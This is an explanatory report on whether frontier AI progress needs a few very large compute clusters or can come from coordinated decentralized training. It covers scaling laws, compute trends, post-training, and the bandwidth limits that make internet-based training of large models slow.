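# Does frontier AI progress need a few very large compute clusters, or mainly coordination among many developers?

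## What does the dispute turn on?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights), and training is the computation that sets them. In 2026, a small group of companies trains the most capable models on enormous numbers of specialized chips. People in and around the industry disagree about whether this has to continue. Some expect the largest training runs to keep producing the best models, so that only organizations able to pay for such runs can advance AI. Others expect many separate contributors to advance it together if they can coordinate, and think the giant facilities matter much less than their builders suppose.

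Jake Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a July 2026 essay in the online magazine Fair Observer, makes the strongest version of the coordination claim. Brukhman sees a network of independent contributors as a third competitor in what most commentators describe as a race between the US and China, and he thinks it is closing the gap faster than either country. His evidence is two recent models, with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, each trained on separately owned computers outside any corporate data center. He says skeptics first called such training impossible, then too expensive, then suitable only for small experiments. He expects large data centers to decline as IBM's mainframes did after the personal computer arrived.

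Brukhman also makes two arguments about money. The first is that a data center can only be built where the grid can supply enough power for a small city, whereas a scattered network uses devices that people have already bought. He puts maintenance and cooling at around half of a data center's total cost. The second is that an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, costs a great deal to build and almost nothing to copy, so its developer in effect subsidizes everyone else. He would solve this by paying the people who supply the computing power, using cryptocurrency payment systems.

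Brukhman has a stake in the answer. He is the founder and chief executive of CoinFund, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies. Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma announced in *Our Investment in Pluralis* that CoinFund had invested in Pluralis, the startup behind the 8-billion-parameter run, in 2024 and then co-led its next funding round. CoinDesk's speaker profile, *Jake Brukhman*, also lists Prime Intellect and Gensyn, which do similar work, among his investments. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his reading of the evidence against someone else's. He also hedged more when the Pluralis deal was new, telling Fortune (2025) that it would change the world "if this works out." The magazine called the investment a bet and possibly a long shot.

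Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, made much the same case in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), two years before Brukhman's essay. He accepted that more computation makes better models and that whoever can assemble the most will make the best ones, but he believed that a swarm of paid contributors could assemble far more than any company. His precedent was Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with roughly 0.24 gigawatts for all the AI chips that Meta planned to buy in 2024. Yang (2026), in *95% of Companies Get Zero Return on AI Investment*, pointed to the more than two billion smartphones, plus laptops and tablets, that sit idle most of the time.

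Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, holds the opposite view. To improve AI, he said in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, "you need to have larger and larger infrastructure to train it." Microsoft sells that infrastructure, so the caution about Brukhman applies here too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly says that frontier AI depends on a capital-intensive system of giant data centers, servers and undersea cables. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the price of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. Even on this view, a huge budget does not guarantee success, because by that account three of the five were not succeeding.

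Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, takes a position between these views. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it concluded that training over the internet is technically feasible even at the scale of the largest runs, but that developers training this way are unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade. Brukhman cites Epoch's finding that such runs are growing about four times as fast as those in data centers, and infers that the only remaining question is when the gap will close. Epoch's forecast for this decade already takes those growth rates into account.

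### How developers build and run a model

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an immense quantity of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the chips calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every parameter to reduce the errors. Each chip processes only a slice of the data, so the chips must share their results before updating the model together and repeating the process. If one part of the system is slow, the rest sits idle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

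After pretraining, developers refine the model further. In reinforcement learning (RL), for example, the model attempts tasks such as math or coding problems, and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. It takes more computation than it used to because many recent models work through a problem at length before answering. The Safety Report attributes most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs, but more of the gains since January 2025 to refinement after pretraining and extra computation during inference.

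Claims about one stage do not automatically apply to another. Yang's examples, for instance, are largely of ordinary devices running models. A phone or laptop may be able to answer questions with a finished model without being able to help make one.

*Compute* is the computation used to train or run a model or, more loosely, the chips that supply it. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the Safety Report, as cited by Inside Privacy. FLOP per second measures speed. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta data center, a leading site, can train at about 3 × 10^20 effective FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take just under four days.

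A *cluster* is a group of AI chips on a fast shared network, which lets them work on one job. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by comparing the peak number of low-precision (8-bit) operations each chip can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only arithmetic, so 100,000 H100-equivalents in one building count the same as 100,000 spread over gaming PCs in people's homes, although the PCs can exchange results only at the speed of a home internet connection.

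A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, regardless of its size or cost. Epoch AI likewise counts a company with comparatively little compute as a frontier developer, at least in principle, if its models are globally competitive, and gives the leading Chinese labs as its example. Whether a frontier model needs a frontier-sized cluster is therefore an empirical question.

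### Four questions in one

Brukhman's essay conflates four questions that can have different answers. Must the chips be in one place? Must they have one owner? Is the scarce input compute or ideas? And does "progress" mean advancing the frontier or following it closely?

Place and ownership are the easiest to confuse. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained the model on multiple groups of 8,960 chips each, spread across more than one data center. The chips worked in step on a single model, and one program with a view of the whole system coordinated them. This is multi-site training, in which the work is spread out geographically but one company controls it. Microsoft is building for the same thing on a larger scale, with dedicated fiber between its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. It is doing so because land and power are hard to find in one place, not to share control.

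Pooled internet training, in which many independent owners train one model together over ordinary connections, is different from one company linking its own data centers. Brukhman conflates the two when he cites Google DeepMind's in-house work on decentralization as a sign that his side is winning. DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links with far less capacity than conventional methods need. But the work is for a company's own distant data centers, and its success would let Google use more of its own chips. The technique may well help pooled projects too, since they also suffer from slow links, but that has yet to be demonstrated.

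"Owner" is a slightly misleading word here. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, and Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of what its parent company owns. But in each case one organization controls what all the chips do during the run. The two questions also bring different difficulties. Epoch AI's study of internet training identifies three, which are slow connections, a mixture of devices that come and go, and the need to trust and coordinate strangers. Slow connections depend mainly on distance and on who can afford private cable. The other two arise because nobody is in charge of all the machines. Epoch thinks good engineering can deal with them and considers bandwidth the more serious obstacle.

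Many participants can also coordinate using conventional facilities, without a network of home computers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

Proponents of coordination disagree about whether compute or ideas are scarce. Long's argument depends on compute being decisive, because the swarm's supposed advantage is that it can gather more of it. Brukhman sometimes argues this way, but he also says that the most important shift under way is toward specialized models that do not need a big laboratory's resources. He cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as proof that clever optimization can beat hardware. Kimi K3 is weak support for pooled training, because it came from one company. If it does show that ideas can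 substitute for compute, then small developers have less need to pool their chips.

Stanford researchers, who have no investor's interest in the outcome, make the ideas argument in their Emerging Technology Review, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Ahead*. They credit efficient methods, careful data selection and worldwide open collaboration with giving open communities high capabilities for a fraction of the usual compute. This coordination consists of publishing methods, releasing weights and improving each other's work, and doesn't require developers to join each other's training runs. It could flourish even if pooled training achieved little, and pooled training could succeed technically even if most good ideas stayed secret.

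The two sides probably talk past each other mainly because they mean different things by "progress". Brukhman quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that pooled training is behind the frontier today, and he agrees. Part of his case is that open communities could build useful models for biology, materials science or mathematics, a more modest goal than leading the frontier. Someone could accept this and still think that only the largest training runs will produce the next jump in general capability.

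Mozilla puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, and in the ranking it reproduces from September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open. The lag is short, but it measures open release and is little evidence of who trained the models or how. The strongest open models came from companies with their own clusters. Developers can also follow a leader through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is cheap, and the Safety Report describes it as a way for advanced capabilities to spread quickly, but it cannot directly advance the state of the art because the teacher has to exist already.

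### Coordination among AI agents

In 2026 "coordination" acquired a second meaning that has little to do with the number of developers. An AI agent is a model with software that lets it plan and act, for instance by writing and running code, and companies now assign many agents to one task. The subtitle of *AI Colonies Are Coming* (Giansiracusa, 2026) places the frontier in what "a colony of them can accomplish together." This differs from Brukhman's thesis because the members of such a colony are typically copies of one company's model, running on chips that the company controls.

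OpenAI's best-known agent swarm is the group of 10,000 that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes swarms as another way of turning compute into performance. How much they add is unsettled. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with harder problems. A September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, however, found some tasks on which a team beat a single agent no matter how long the single agent had. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who has spoken most about the Navier-Stokes result, gave the swarm less than a tenth of the credit and the underlying model the rest. He could not say whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because running 10,000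 is so expensive that OpenAI had not compared the two.

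## Why would a larger training run produce a better model?

The case for giant clusters starts from a pattern that researchers have measured many times. When developers train language models by the same method with more and more compute, the models' errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, called a scaling law. A curve fitted to small models predicts the errors of larger ones reasonably well.

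More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which reduces prediction error. A model that predicts text better is usually better at other tasks too, such as answering exam questions or writing code. So among developers with equally good methods, the one with the largest training run should end up with the best model. The evidence that larger training runs reduce prediction error is strong. Most of the disagreement arises because the link between prediction and useful skill is looser and developers' methods are often not equally good.

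### The Chinchilla relations

The usual reference is a 2022 experiment at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to spend a fixed compute budget. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training compute for such models follows a simple rule:

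C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. A developer who wants to double the size of a model must therefore double the compute or halve the data.

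Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final prediction error, or loss, with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. Researchers estimate the constants from the training runs. Only the size and data errors can shrink, so together they are the reducible error.

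Spending the whole compute budget on model size leaves the error from limited data unchanged, and spending it all on data leaves the error from limited model size unchanged. The best split depends on the exponents α and β, which are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore barely depends on the budget. Because the ratio stays near 20, the best model size and the best amount of data each grow with the square root of compute. With four times the compute, the best model has twice the parameters and trains on twice the text.

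Developers had been favoring larger models over more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into size, so that ten times the compute meant a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Because Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, parameter count is a poor stand-in for compute.

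DeepMind's published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the data from the colors of the points in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. They got different constants because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 20 implied by the corrected ones, and contradicted DeepMind's two other methods and Chinchilla's own design.

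### What ten times the compute buys

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, training compute C is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The error from limited model size is 0.081 and the error from limited data is 0.075, so the reducible error is 0.157 and the total loss is 1.974.

Now multiply the compute by ten. Parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size error drops to 0.055 and the data error to 0.049. The reducible error is now 0.104, a fall of 34%. (DeepMind's original constants give a fall of 30%.)

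Each further tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible error, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking. Halving the reducible error takes roughly 49 times the compute. The gains are smaller still as a share of the total loss, which in the example falls from 1.974 to 1.921, a drop of less than 3%. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect model would reach only about 16%.

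Ten times the money brings only a small drop in the loss, but that can probably reflect a large improvement on the hard parts of the text. The loss is an average over all text, and much of it is easy to predict. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes a noticeable earlier jump, in which GPT-3's text was plainly better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts beyond the smaller model. Both sides accept that diminishing returns are part of the scaling laws, but they disagree about whether removing the next third of the reducible error is worth the price.

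The formula should be applied cautiously to today's largest runs, which are more than 100,000 times bigger than the largest run in which Hoffmann and colleagues held the compute budget fixed (3 × 10^21 FLOP). Following it also takes a great deal of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^27 FLOP about 58 trillion. Many developers now train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends instead because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model is cheap to run afterwards.

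### How large training runs have become

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six times). At that rate, compute doubles about every five months, and it has grown roughly 10,000-fold overall. The largest run in that estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

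Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so most figures are estimates. The good ones are calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where a developer has released neither, Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ more than sixfold depending on the method. Epoch's benchmark-based figure is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, gives about 4 × 10^26.

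The figures for 2026 are even less certain. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest-ever training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells, at its Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement gives no total in FLOP, but *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the same site could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP once it holds 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Scaling that down to 100,000 chips gives around 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's total. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because it depends on how long OpenAI ran the chips and how heavily it used them.

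| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10^23 | Published parameters and tokens | Firm |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and run length | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.6 to 4 × 10^26 | Benchmark scores; other outside estimates | Sources differ sixfold |
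| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, run length and xAI's statements | High precision |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3 to 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimates | Moderate |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About 10^27 | Number of chips only | Speculative |

A training scale that only the leaders can afford becomes common within a few years. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 used. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In a typical year, though, only about three notable models have used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Following a few years behind therefore gets easier with time, but a developer who wants to lead has to keep up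 with a largest run that grows fivefold every year.

### Where the growth came from, and why runs cannot get much longer

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI separated these effects for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. The number of chips therefore accounts for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. Multiplied together, the three rates come to a little less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch measured directly, because some models lack data on one factor or another.

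Faster chips also give more computation per dollar, so costs have risen more slowly than compute, but they have still grown about 3.5 times a year. This rising cost is the most obvious reason so few organizations compete at the frontier.

Run length can't keep contributing its third of the growth in training compute, because a developer who starts a run is more or less committed to the chips and methods of that day, and both improve quickly. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that chips give about 1.35 times more computation per dollar each year. Waiting a year therefore makes the same money go about four times as far (3 × 1.35 = 4.05).

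Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training T years before it. It gets T years of computation, but with technology that is 4.05^T times less efficient than the technology available at the end. The useful work is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is greatest when T is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 0.715 years. This is 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate. A one-year run would lose only about 6% of the useful work, but a two-year run would lose more than half.

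Epoch found that training runs for leading models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expected them to reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute can grow only through more chips and faster ones. If both kept their pace, compute growth would slow from five times a year to about 3.6. To make up the difference, developers would have to build larger clusters sooner or, as Epoch points out, spread a run across several clusters.

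### The year the runs stopped growing

In 2025, larger training runs no longer seemed to reliably produce better models. Until then, OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, released in February after a very large pretraining run, disappointed many people. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better at many useful tasks, although Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it.

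Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a temporary period when adding compute to post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, improved models more than adding the same amount to pretraining. Developers had been using about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024 they learned to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The dollar figures are rough, but they show why a company short of chips would choose the smaller run.

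Developers cannot keep scaling up post-training at so little expense. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If they started at one percent of pretraining compute, they would match it in about eight months, and tripling post-training compute after that would be expensive. Epoch's analysts therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. They also noted that, despite the smaller final training run, OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

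Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for about three months. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and test ideas. He did not expect a new pretraining run of that size before 2027.

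GPT-4.5 probably didn't fall short of the scaling laws. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Meta's methods presumably changed little in that time, so the differences between the models come mostly from scale. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the score that their trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. But other ways to get the same improvement had become much cheaper, and OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

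Scaling laws can hold even when the largest training run does not produce the best model. Epoch notes that for two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. The models with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their best rivals. A developer with better methods could stay at the frontier throughout that period without the largest run.

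### Are the returns fading?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks this was more than a pause. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, puts Aya's parameter count at 4.5% of BLOOM's. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions being followed, distillation, and letting a model look up documents. She expects future gains to come from computation when a model is used, synthetic data, and better interfaces between people and models.

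The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they seem because they are based on parameter counts, while the scaling laws are about compute. Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on Epoch's figures, more than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, because Meta trained it on far more text. The smaller models that win are also newer than the larger ones they beat, so the comparisons mix the effect of size with the effect of better methods, which help large runs too. Among models released around the same time by the same developer, as in the Llama 3 family, more compute still produced better results.

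Hooker's argument is stronger on what scaling laws predict. They forecast pretraining error, but nobody has an equally dependable formula for how well a model will write code or reason about medicine. Scores on particular tasks often rise in irregular jumps, and too few very large models exist to forecast them confidently. Hooker had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay about laws that single out AI models by their training compute. An investor who commits billions to a larger cluster can be fairly sure of lower pretraining error but has to guess how much that will be worth.

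*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the case more quantitatively, fitting scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute. On that curve, each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points, and accuracy levels off near 95%. But scores on any exam marked out of 100 have to level off somewhere, so a flat curve near the top is as much evidence about the exam as about the models. Two models that score about the same on an easy test can differ widely on a harder one.

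### What the 2026 models suggest about pretraining

Epoch's forecast about GPT-6 held up, since OpenAI called Astra its largest run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment," so the company evidently did not think pretraining was finished. It is also planning to use more GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of getting 400,000 online for whatever comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

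Astra's gains over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were very uneven. Its score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done through a computer's command line, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where little room for improvement remained, it rose from 94.6% to 96.0%. But the gain was also small on DeepSWE, a software engineering test with plenty of room left, where the score rose from 72.7% to 74.1%. On the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of both at 65.7.

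OpenAI changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and the methods together and has not said how much each contributed, so nobody outside the labs can say how much of Astra's improvement came from pretraining. Epoch's broader index of capabilities suggests that reinforcement learning has made a large difference. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Pretraining is now one of several sources of progress, as the International AI Safety Report also found, and developers returned to it once they had the chips.

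The scaling argument shows that total compute matters, but it doesn't depend on where the chips are or who owns them, as long as they work as a single training run. In remarks transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to train it on several. By tmychow's estimate, the model still landed on the trend. OpenAI put Astra, its next record run, on one site, and Transformer describes training across clusters as less efficient. The loss in efficiency depends on how often the chips have to exchange results and how fast the links between them are.

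## Why is a large model usually trained in one place?

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work back through it to calculate the gradient (the backward pass) and then update the parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V3, in about 235,000 of these steps, according to Epoch AI's figures.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. At 32 bits each, 671 billion parameters take up about 2.7 terabytes, and Nvidia's GB300 chip has just under 0.3 terabytes of memory. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, which must exchange results. How much they exchange, and how often, depends on what the developer divides.

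### What the chips exchange

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different text from the batch, so each copy computes a slightly different gradient. Before the update, the copies add their gradients together so that they all make the same change. They do this only once per step, but a gradient contains one number for every parameter. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter, one while the copies add up their gradients and another while they share the totals.

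Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations across several chips. Most of the work in each layer of a language model is multiplying very large grids of numbers, or matrices. Each chip does part of a multiplication and gets only part of the answer, so the chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. If they combine results after every multiplication, a model with 120 layers and two such multiplications per layer needs 480 exchanges in a single training step, half in the forward pass and half in the backward pass.

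Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages, each run by a different group of chips. Each stage passes its output activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates for each token, to the next stage. During the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. DeepSeek-V3 has only 7,168 activations per token at each handover, so little data moves. But if a whole batch went through eight stages as a single unit, only one stage would be working at any moment, and the chips would be idle seven-eighths of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With P stages and m microbatches, the chips are idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, or 11% for eight stages and 56 microbatches.

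Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. When different chips hold different experts, the chips must exchange data at every such layer, first to deliver the tokens and then to collect the results.

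Large runs combine these methods because each one becomes less efficient as it divides the work into more parts, while the number of chips is the product of all the divisions. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 chips as 64 copies of the model, each with eight pipeline stages, and each stage split across eight chips by tensor parallelism.

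### How fast the links are

A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the delay before the data arrives. Both get worse with distance. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Nvidia on a system where each chip can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its group of 72, but only about 100 gigabytes per second with chips elsewhere in the cluster. A typical home connection can upload 60 megabits (0.0075 gigabytes) per second, about 13,000 times slower than the link between groups.

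The gap in latency is similar. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the report on Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run, gives a delay of a few microseconds in a conventional cluster and a round trip of tens to hundreds of milliseconds between internet users.

Even within one company's site, the delay between chips grows with distance. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta cluster that spans several buildings on a campus, as they think any cluster with more than 100,000 GPUs must. The delay between chips in different racks in the same zone of a building is 7 times longer than between chips in the same rack. It is 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings.

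Engineers match each kind of parallelism to a link that suits how often it communicates. Tensor parallelism stays within a server or a tightly linked group because it communicates often. Pipeline stages can be further apart. Data parallelism can cover the longest distances, since the copies of the model exchange gradients only once per step and can do much of that while they calculate. Meta kept each copy within one zone or building and sent only gradients between buildings. Communication adds almost no time if it finishes before the chips need the results, so a large cluster can move huge amounts of data and still keep its chips busy.

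### The 5,000-year training run

Epoch AI has worked out how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home connections. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. For each update, a participant has to transfer two numbers per parameter at 32 bits each:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits, or 5.4 terabytes

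Sending the data for one update at 60 million bits per second takes a little over 8 days. At that rate, 235,000 updates would take about 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

| Link | Bandwidth | Time to move 5.4 terabytes over one link |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one group of 72 | 900 GB/s | 6 seconds |
| Between groups in a cluster | 100 GB/s | 54 seconds |
| Home upload | 0.0075 GB/s | 8 days |

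A real cluster exchanges data faster than the table suggests because it spreads each copy of the model over many chips, and each chip has its own link. If 64 chips share a copy, each moves only 84 gigabytes per exchange, which takes less than a second at 100 gigabytes per second. All 235,000 exchanges would then take a little over two days, and the chips could calculate during much of that time.

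The 5,000-year figure is a worst case for communication, since nobody would train a model this way. Using 16-bit numbers for the gradients would halve it, and a connection of one gigabit per second would cut it to about 300 years. But the example is optimistic in assuming that every participant's machine has enough memory for the whole model. Epoch AI calculates that with ordinary data parallelism at 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take under ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters.

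### Why larger batches do not solve the problem

If each update takes 8 days to communicate, a 100-day run would have time for only 12 updates. To make up for having so few, each batch would have to contain more than a trillion tokens, and nearly all the text in a batch that large would be wasted.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient that the developer would get from all possible text, much as a poll is an estimate of public opinion. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. When the batch is very large, any two batches give almost the same gradient, and doubling the size adds little. The changeover comes around the critical batch size. They tested this account on tasks ranging from image recognition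 to the video game Dota 2 and found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. They also found this relation between the number of steps S and the amount of data E needed to reach a given quality:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps a run needs with unlimited batch size, and E_min is the amount of data it needs with very small batches. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum of each. At ten times that size, it needs 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum data, which is 45% fewer steps but 5.5 times as much computation as at the critical size. If DeepSeek's batches were close to the critical size, even infinitely large ones would only halve the number of steps, and the run over home connections would still take more than 2,500 years.

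DeepSeek's batches were probably in that region. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula in which the best batch size grows with the 0.566 power of the training data, which gives about 19 million tokens per batch for 14.8 trillion training tokens. A formula from DeepSeek's own earlier work gives about 99 million, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a critical batch size of about 35 million. These estimates are extrapolated from smaller runs and differ fivefold, but a batch of a trillion tokens would be more than 10,000 times the highest one.

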